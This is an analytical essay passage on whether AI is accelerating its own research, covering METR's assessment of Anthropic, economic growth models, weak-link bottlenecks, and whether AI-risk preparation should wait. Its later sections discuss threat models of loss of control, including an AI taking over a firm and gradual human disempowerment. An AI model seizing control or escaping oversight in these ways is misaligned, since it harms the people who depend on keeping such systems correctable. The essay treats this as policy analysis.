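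The dispute was largely about the size of φ. While tools do only some of the steps in research, φ stays small. If computers instantly did half the work of designing a chip, the design would take half as long, and even faster computers would save no more time. Once machines do every step, doubling their output doubles the research effort, and φ is about 1. Hanson's harmless loops all involve tools that do only some of the steps, so they can't rule out an explosion once machines do them all. They are better evidence about the period when people still do some of the steps.

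### METR at Anthropic

For many years after that exchange, nobody had good measurements from inside a company whose AI was helping to build its successor. The best so far come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

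The figure rests partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest unreleased models.

Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

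METR attributed most of the present acceleration to AI, and guessed the share might be about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though it thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet replace them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls on the company's chat system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and a speed-up for one person does not mean an equal speed-up for the company.

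Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to state exactly how much.

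METR named several ways it could be wrong. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated gains in real use.

Anthropic's public position changed during the autumn. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, the company told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its private central estimate was just below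 two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The company and the evaluator agree on the direction but disagree about whether the doubling has already happened. A company about to sell shares has reasons to appear to be progressing quickly, which is another reason to let outsiders see the redacted evidence.

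A doubled pace isn't enough to determine how strong the loop is. If AI caused 80 percent of the added speed, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. A loop with a strength of about 0.44 would eventually reach that pace and then hold it. But a self-sustaining loop could produce an equally modest speedup after one year. In the first row of the table above, the second doubling is only about six weeks shorter than the first.

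### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress is harder than it sounds. Suppose better software has supplied half of progress and larger training runs the other half. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software has supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

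Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. A twofold to threefold speed-up in software then requires four to nine times as much research labour. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes more and more help from AI. Her very uncertain figure for today is about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passes outside, and she notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls.

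*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers work 1.6 times as fast but that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are only part of progress. Greenblatt had expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's figure, if it is right, is well above that range.

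Code output alone doesn't settle how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. His calculation holds only if each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

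Tadepalli has a different objection to the share METR gave to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, their experiments become more valuable, so a sensible company buys more computers to run them. Part of the resulting progress is then due to the computers. If labour and experimental computing power both rise by a factor of 2.5, software progress in Greenblatt's equation also rises by a factor of 2.5. The extra labour alone would have raised it by a factor of only about 1.66, which is less than half of the gain. For this reason, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training runs, but those are a separate use of computers.

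If Tadepalli is right, AI raised Anthropic's pace by less than 1.5 times, and the strength of the loop that would produce this lasting gain falls to a third or less. But this correction is less reassuring than it seems. If a company buys computers because its AI has made them more useful, those purchases are part of the loop as long as the company can keep paying for them.

### Do the ideas run out first?

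In September, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who expects very fast AI progress, made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he estimated that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which could raise the long-run pace of progress by at most a quarter.

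Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80 percent of the time were ones that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. A rule of thumb based on public tests puts that length at about four hours for a model of that period, 16 times as long. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but he doubts that this explains so large a gap. He also cites a chart in which Anthropic's models collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of research tasks but completed none alone.

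These figures are strong evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory, but weaker evidence about its effect on a laboratory that people run. A model that fails one time in seven is useless without supervision but may still save an expert hours, and METR traced the acceleration at Anthropic mainly to this kind of assistance.

Naam also argues that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, and that further acceleration needs exponentially more computing power and money. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* he adds that running more copies of a model in parallel helps to solve many problems sooner but does little to solve harder ones, and that the benefit may soon stop growing. In the growth equation, this means a small λ for extra copies. He concedes that there is little experimental data. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people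 credit to a large group of agents working together, is difficult to reconcile with his argument.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending, according to a summary by the economist Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is evidence that β is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely, but whether one is still possible depends on how β compares with φλ. Past spending is a poor guide to that comparison because people did most of the research and φ was small.

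The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects φ to jump. He argues that AI research resembles the areas of mathematics where AI recently went from failure to superhuman results, because in both, researchers can check many of the answers, and persistently trying a wide range of borrowed ideas often works. Today's models already work at about ten times human speed. An automated researcher that also worked nights and weekends would do roughly 50 times as much each week as a person.

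By Greenblatt's equation, 50 times the labour would make software progress only about 8.6 times as fast if computing power for experiments stayed fixed. That would still be a very large speedup, but it would begin to fade unless computing power also multiplied or ideas stayed easy to find. Patel's comparison with mathematics is also weaker for large training runs, where a researcher may have to use many expensive chips for weeks before learning whether an idea works.

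Smith reduces the dispute to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Wu's rough calculation, also from September, found that the feedback loops were not strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appeared to be getting stronger. For now, this supports Naam, Garicano and Imas. METR's assessment, two months later, bears on Naam's premise that there was no sign yet of faster progress. But Epoch AI had already found acceleration on three of four measures. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

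Several people have nevertheless extrapolated the recent trend. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year, and Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027. Both projections assume that the loop's strength is above 1, but nobody has yet measured it. A better test would follow one company through several generations of models, recording its labour and computing power each time. If progress kept speeding up after allowing for these outside inputs, the loop would be sustaining itself. If the pace rose and then levelled off, Naam would be largely right, even though AI had made research permanently faster.

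### From AI research to other work

AI research could become a self-sustaining loop inside AI companies while much of the slow scenario still holds outside them. Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. His reasons concern adoption, so they don't support Hanson's timetable for building the machines. A strong loop would shorten that timetable.

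Wu distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on tests of AI research, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. She suggests that AI systems might become very good at improving their own scores without becoming much better at anything else. That possibility would support Hanson's view more. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure what it implied for broader, loosely defined work. In the thousand-task example with two separate groups, this narrow self-improvement would bring forward the dates for the clean tasks but leave the messy ones, such as running a café, close to their old timetable.

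## How would the economy change as machines take over tasks one at a time?

Machines could become very good at clean tasks but stay poor at messy ones, and total output might hardly change for years. Economists explain this with the task model of automation, in which every product or service requires many tasks and firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

A machine can take over a task without being better at it than a person. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour and finishes four pages, while a machine costs $3 an hour and finishes one. The translator's pages cost $10 each and the machine's cost $3, so the firm uses the machine. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a machine does a task when its productivity relative to a person's is higher than its cost relative to the person's wage. In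 this example, the machine is a quarter as productive but costs less than a tenth as much. Tasks therefore pass to machines when machines improve or get cheaper, or when wages rise.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson built a model of this kind in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), about a decade before he began telling people that AI was centuries away. He imagined all jobs in a line, from those where people have the smallest advantage over computers to those where they have the largest. Computers do every job up to a certain point, and people do the rest. Jobs complement one another, so people's work becomes more valuable when computers do their jobs well. As computers get steadily cheaper, the dividing point moves along the line, and the model has no particular date on which someone invents machine intelligence.

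Several assumptions simplify the mathematics. Firms can build new machines instantly, and the machines never wear out. Technology improves at a fixed pace however fast the economy grows, and interest rates stay constant. Employers pay workers what one more worker would add to output. Hanson also left out the possibility of new kinds of jobs.

In this model, wages are proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people still do, so machines can raise wages for a long time before they begin to lower them. If machines go from doing 5 percent of jobs to 10 percent while output per person grows by 20 percent, people lose about a twentieth of their jobs and wages rise by 14 percent. If machines later go from 80 to 90 percent of jobs while output per person grows by 50 percent, people lose half of their remaining jobs and wages fall by a quarter.

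Hanson calculated the effect on growth with a simpler version, in which computers either can't replace people at all or can do any job:

growth = (g + h·n + m·c) / (1 − k − m)

Here g is the rate at which general technology improves (1 percent a year), n is the rate at which the human population grows (1.5 percent), and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 percent a year, which halves their price every two years). The other letters are the percentages by which output rises when one input rises by 1 percent: h is 0.25 for human labour, m is 0.02 for computers, and k is 0.5 for all other capital. Once machines can replace people, the 0.25 moves from h to m.

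Before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

After: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

In Hanson's model, an economy that had doubled every 16 years starts doubling every 18 months. The top of the fraction grows because machines that get cheaper every year now do the work of a slowly growing population. The bottom shrinks because firms can use their output to build more workers. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, so a salary of $40,000 would fall to $1,250 in ten years. People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of all capital, since their income from it would grow with the economy. Hanson also considered a case where customers keep paying for some services only because a human provides them. If that left h at 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months and wages would keep rising.

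Hanson called these figures conservative. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. He set that variant aside because he didn't want his results to depend on unusual assumptions.

In the main model, machines take over jobs one by one, but the handover can be quick. Hanson's example ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years, and wages fall by about a quarter. Even if the advantage differed by a factor of a million between those two points and output per person grew by only 2.8 percent a year, the same shift would take about forty years.

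Falling computer prices alone would therefore not produce a transition lasting centuries. In the slow scenario, the pace depends on how fast software improves. Hanson's 2001 model allows for improving software but can't be used to estimate the rate of improvement. He later surveyed researchers to try to estimate it.

The 2001 paper also cites a projection Hanson made from economic history. His median estimate was that, around 2025, the world economy would shift to doubling every one or two years. He warned that the uncertainty was large, and the shift hasn't happened.

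Wages don't have to fall in the end, either. Hanson noted that they could keep rising if people's advantage grew without limit, and fast enough, towards the far end of the line of tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a similar condition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, where machines automate increasingly complex tasks and wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks that are more complex still. Nobody knows whether human work has an endless supply of such tasks.

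### Weak links

Hanson's model also depends heavily on the assumption that very good work on some jobs can make up for poor work on others. The elasticity of substitution measures how far this is possible. It is 1 in Hanson's model and lower in many recent models.

Suppose a product needs two equally important tasks, and a machine starts doing one of them a million times faster. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks is 1, output rises to √(1,000,000 × 1), or a thousand times its original level. If the elasticity is one half, output rises to 2 / (1/1,000,000 + 1/1), just under double its original level. The second task has become a weak link, a slow task that limits total output however fast the others become.

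The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. He has been on leave since the end of June to work at Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article. Part of the idea goes back to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal, the O-ring, brittle. The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of economic development on the principle that one bad part can ruin a product even if everything else works.

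If a worker does a job of ten one-hour steps in sequence and a machine makes five of them instant, the job takes five hours and output doubles. With eight instant steps, output is five times the original, and with nine it is ten times, so automating the ninth step alone doubles output. Once the machine does the tenth step too, nothing in the job limits output. In general, if a fraction f of the work can't go any faster, output can't exceed 1/f times its original level. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies this rule as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel computers.

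The example assumes that the worker can spend the saved hours on the remaining steps. If ten specialists could each do only one step, making nine of the steps instant would not raise output. Real work lies between these cases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the general formula. If machines make unlimited free output on a share s of the work, and the elasticity σ is below 1, total output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)). An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same results as the ten-step job.

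| Share of work that becomes free and unlimited | Output, elasticity 0.2 | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.007 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 4.6 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, describes two of these cases. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so making all of it free would raise output modestly. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. The table gives the same result for an elasticity of 0.2.

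Jones, an economist, also notes that an economist's desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which hypothesis to test and which data to use. Average US income has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electrification, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them raised the rate for long. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, because new ideas become harder to find.

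Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if machines eventually take over nearly all the weak links. He and Christopher Tonetti simulated this with a model based on US history, in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In their January 2026 draft, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would be if growth had not sped up, and 19 percent higher by 2060.

Weak links also affect pay within a single occupation. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating even 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise wages by making the remaining work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job. Hanson describes the same rise and fall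 of wages on a larger scale.

The theory casts doubt on Hanson's proposed warning sign, AI's share of world income. In his 2001 model, computers' share of income rises in proportion to the jobs they do, so the share is a good measure of automation. With weak links, the share can fall as machines spread. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones reported that the share of US output paid to computers fell from about 3 to 2 percent over 25 years. People used far more computers, but prices fell even faster. If competition cuts AI companies' prices sharply, the share could stay low while machines take over a lot of work.

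### Rapid automation in a calm economy

Suppose machines take over another 2 percent of the economy's work every year and do it at no cost, reaching half of all work after 25 years. That is much faster than the slow scenario allows. With an elasticity of 0.2, output would end up 19 percent higher than otherwise, adding about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), US output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has averaged 1.6 percent since. Automating half of all work would therefore only return productivity growth to its pace before 2007.

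With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double over the same 25 years, adding an obvious 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their own model but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Slow growth is therefore evidence against rapid automation only if other work can easily make up for the weak links. Delays in adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, would keep growth slow for longer. Slow growth is consistent with Hanson's slow scenario, but also with fast machines whose output is limited by slower human work.

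Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to bottlenecks in production. The economists see these as serious constraints, while the researchers expect large effects on growth within decades or even years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed experts and similarly found that most of the disagreement came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how fast they thought AI would improve.

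There is also a strong case for faster growth. In the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, partly because he thinks automation will come earlier than the paper allows. The ten-step job shows why timing matters so much. Someone who expects machines to master nine steps by 2040 and someone who expects ten nearly agree about the technology, but their forecasts for output are very different.

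### Twenty years of automation ratings

Total output is a poor guide, so a better test would look at which jobs machines are taking over. Hanson ran such a test with Keller Scholl, a graduate student, and his ratings of American occupations come from it. At the time, many people believed an automation revolution had begun. According to Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, the moderator of a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019 cited a study saying that about a quarter of American jobs could disappear within ten years, and six of the twelve candidates addressed the question.

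In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a new kind of automation should change the total amount of automation, its pace, and the kinds of jobs that machines take over. In *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for such changes in 1,505 expert reports that rated how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict the ratings from pay, employment, two expert measures of which jobs were vulnerable to automation, and 251 job characteristics from a government database.

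The 25 ordinary job characteristics explained about 55 percent of the differences between ratings. Pay, employment and the experts' measures explained about 15 percent, and adding them to the job characteristics explained little more. The 25 characteristics made sense for traditional kinds of automation. Their link with the ratings held steady for the whole period, while the jobs came to have more of the characteristics that suit machines.

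This study is good evidence for Hanson for the period it covers. Deep learning had been advancing quickly since 2012, and by 2019 it had not visibly changed which jobs machines took over. Weak links can keep a new technology from showing up in output figures, but it should still show up in ratings of the jobs it enters. However, the data average fewer than two reports per job across two decades, so the study could easily have missed a change in a few occupations. The study shows that warnings about automation were premature in 2019, which is a reason to check today's warnings against data but not to dismiss them.

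### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to look for weak links in 2026, because AI has advanced furthest there and programmers leave records of every stage of their work. They write lines of code, group related changes into "commits", and submit those in "pull requests" for others to review. Approved code becomes part of a project and eventually reaches users in a release.

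Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, as they adopted three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents, the next generation, write and edit code under the developer's supervision. Autonomous agents take a task and return finished changes. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because many developers in the adopter's own year were probably using AI privately.

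| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage because people still have to review the code, decide what to build and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage fits these results. Because of these human steps, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code probably also overstates how much faster its research is going.

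The researchers also counted new programs in four large app marketplaces. The number rose, sharply in Apple's store and in Google's store for browser extensions, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. They may be worse than earlier apps, or people may need more time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

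The study is also not a randomised experiment, and a developer may adopt a new tool just as a busy period begins. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They had no direct measure of quality. They also couldn't see the software that companies write for their own use, such as payroll systems, which doesn't appear on app stores but may account for much of AI's value.

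The weak links in software are also moving. Autocomplete only helps people write lines of code, and on its own it raised releases by 10 percent. Autonomous agents produce commits and pull requests, so fewer human stages remain after their work. In the researchers' model, a gain of a given size adds more to final output the later in the process it comes. Releases are now up 30 percent, only four years after the first of these tools came out. The next large gain will probably depend on whether people can trust AI to review code, not just write it.

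### The US economy so far

Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from Anthropic's research institute, found that AI's effects on the US labour market had been small up to September 2026, although people were using it much more. Evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations was mixed. They say these facts are equally consistent with effects that stay small and with an economy at the very beginning of an extreme change.

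One study compares three scenarios to 2030 without attaching a probability to any of them. AI raises US output above what it would otherwise have been by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The study also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI, and the median answers led to a result close to the substantial scenario.

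The scenarios cover only cognitive work and leave out rapid progress in robots. They also give AI-driven research a small role, because research in the model still depends on physical tasks, and the researchers say they have probably underestimated that role. Almost all the difference between the three paths comes after 2027, so the 2026 figures can't be used to tell which one the economy is on. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations, including electricians and construction workers, is 34 percent higher because their work has become the bottleneck.

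## If change were this slow, should preparation for AI risk wait?

The figures for 2026 fit both a modest change and the start of an extreme one, so people have to decide how much to prepare before they know which is coming. Hanson based his answer on the slow scenario. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said AI would deserve a fair bit of effort once it was a big part of the world, but that it was probably too early then.

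### The case for waiting

People who wait will have more money and know more. If a donor invests $1 million at 5 percent a year instead of spending it on research, it grows to about $130 million in a century. Even if researchers' pay rises by 2 percent a year, the donor's heirs can hire about 18 times as many researchers as the donor could today. Those researchers will also know what the machines look like, how firms use them and what tends to go wrong.

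Hanson thinks that useful safety work usually needs a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, and change the plan accordingly. Most of the failures they imagine never occur, but they need a plan in order to imagine them. Hanson also expects problems to appear while they are still small. Car crashes, for example, are local and each kills few people, so engineers could learn about safety from them. He allows for exceptions, such as weapons that rival countries would do better to ban by treaty before either side builds them.

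Hanson's example of starting too early is to ask people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police intrusions on privacy. They could have founded a field to study nuclear conflict, but its members would have had to keep it going for nine centuries before anyone understood the atom. He said a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

Hanson also worried about public trust. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, so people may not listen when it really is. He thought warnings about robots had the same problem. An engineer loses credibility if she says that a pipe will break soon and it holds, but not if she says only that it could break. A hundred experts can word their warnings this carefully, but they can't control what 100,000 fans say.

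Hanson wanted some work to continue, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come to prepare. He thought a dozen people might be enough, or a hundred if the topic also produced interesting ideas in areas such as decision theory. He mainly objected to how much attention AI risk took up among people who think seriously about the future. He suggested a system for tracking the problems AI still couldn't handle, so that people would know when to start.

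He accepted one strong reason to start early. If a single AI might appear suddenly and then be beyond anyone's influence, people can act only beforehand, and since nobody knows when it might appear, they have to act now. In 2017 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that, as far as he could tell, this was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now.

### The outside view of AI control

Some readers complained that Hanson was ignoring worries that didn't involve an intelligence explosion. He answered with the 2017 Overcoming Bias post that describes the slow scenario. For his outside view, which predicts a new case from the record of similar cases, he chose the records of physical devices and social organisations.

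Most software in his scenario does narrow tasks, as devices do. The main dangers are that it does its task badly or that an enemy takes it over. Doing the task very well adds little danger, except in war. The harder cases are broad tasks such as investment, management, law and government. People have long given such tasks to organisations that can slip out of control, from royal courts to government agencies. They learned to manage these organisations with laws, property rights, constitutions and chains of command, mostly after seeing real failures. Late corrections can be expensive because early designs become hard to change, but he thought people would pay when control mattered enough.

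He also argued that losses would fall mostly on the people closest to the failure, who therefore have good reason to prevent it. Customers who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors may lose money if an AI runs their firm badly. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on the same blog, he added that a taxi firm would quickly notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to the right places. An AI takeover of a whole firm would resemble the management coups that owners already guard against. Liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders.

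The local-loss argument depends more on AI systems being separate than on progress being slow. If two taxi firms use different software, a failure in one firm's software does not endanger the other firm, but if both rent the same general-purpose model, a hidden fault could affect them on the same day, along with a bank and a police department that also rent it.

In his post, Hanson expects an economy run by software to double about every month, which is about 180 times as fast as today's, and says that wars and revolutions could speed up with it. If they sped up by the same factor, an upheaval that now comes every fifty years would come about every three months. Hanson concluded that people who do not speed up with the world will need protectors who do, such as brain emulations or friendly software. Even after centuries of gradual change, people might have very little time to correct mistakes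 at the end, which is a reason to test those protections well before then.

### A modest chance of a faster path

Waiting could be a mistake even for someone who thinks the slow scenario is probably right. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that high stakes and uncertainty together justify caution and research. He thinks it is unreasonable to be confident that the risk is negligible, and also unreasonable to ignore a non-negligible risk.

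A small model shows how much early work this justifies. Suppose the chance that AI arrives soon is p. Money spent now helps only in that case, and money saved helps only if AI arrives late, by which time it has grown by a factor of G. If each doubling of the budget is equally valuable in either case, the best share x to spend now is the one that maximises

p · log(x) + (1 − p) · log((1 − x) · G)

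The best share to spend now equals the probability of early arrival (x = p), however much the remaining money would grow (G). A 10 percent chance of early arrival justifies spending a tenth of the money now, even if the rest would grow a hundredfold. A forecaster who gives even odds of human-level AI by 2050 should spend about half now. This is close to Hanson's rule in the AI Impacts interview that effort should be roughly proportional to a scenario's probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. On this reasoning, the slow scenario would justify leaving early work undone only if it were practically certain.

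### Research fields take time

The AI Impacts interviewers told Hanson that many people wanted to build up a research field early, on the assumption that today's problems would have something in common with later ones. He had no objection to preparing for AI built with current methods if that might arrive within 20 years, but he thought it unlikely.

This reply accepts the slow scenario's small steps but rejects its timescale, because field-building is urgent only if AI may be decades away. In the earlier example of 100 discoveries spread over two centuries, human-level AI has only a 1 percent chance of arriving before about year 156. If training a field's students and teachers takes 20 years, that work could safely begin around year 135.

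Hanson's tracking system could replace a guess about the date, but it would have to give warning early enough. Wiblin describes expert opinion turning quickly in 2026. As he finished researching why people were becoming pessimistic about AI progress, the mood reversed. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had said that AI agents didn't work well and would need another decade. A system that relied on such judgements might have given only months of notice, while a field takes twenty years to build.

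Other parts of the 2019 argument now favour starting preparation now. Engineers have concrete systems to examine, and those systems fail in public. A commenter on one of Hanson's 2026 posts on Overcoming Bias called recent news about a swarm of OpenAI agents the best warning shot people were likely to get. Hanson told AI Impacts that it was fine to work on existing problems, such as computer security and deepfakes. By that standard, work on controlling today's AI agents is not premature, however far away human-level AI may be.

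### Harm without a sudden event

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept far more of the slow scenario. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves by small steps and no AI plots to seize power.

In this account, economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems need human work. Workers receive about 60 percent of US national income, and household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, as well as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If machines did all this work, governments and firms would lose much of their reason to look after people.

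Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways this could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps close human oversight makes slower decisions and loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for work that machines may soon do, which makes the machines more necessary. The most troubling example is state support for people who have lost their jobs, which helps them financially but gives the state power over them while it depends less on their taxes.

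Hanson expects people to prevent a loss of control because they would suffer from it. But here each firm gains by handing over its decisions, while everybody bears the loss. There is also no crash to learn from. If workers' 60 percent share of income fell steadily to zero over two centuries, it would drop 0.3 percentage points a year, or 1.2 points per US presidential term. Voters might hardly notice, although they would have fifty presidential elections in which to respond.

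In a 2017 post, Hanson argued that law and property would protect people along with software. A law that stops one program from stealing from another may also stop it from stealing from a person. He expected organisations to keep wasting money and harbouring parasites, but people to still get more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments have often seized property and removed rights, and that the damage was limited because such regimes have so far always depended on people.

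Their best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue. Such governments depend less on their citizens and can become less answerable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. This suggests that institutions matter most if they are strong before the money arrives. Hanson might agree, since his two alternatives to early AI research were to save and to improve the general institutions that people use to control organisations. Kulveit and colleagues also want stronger human control over institutions, and propose measuring, for example, AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. This work can start long before human-level AI exists.

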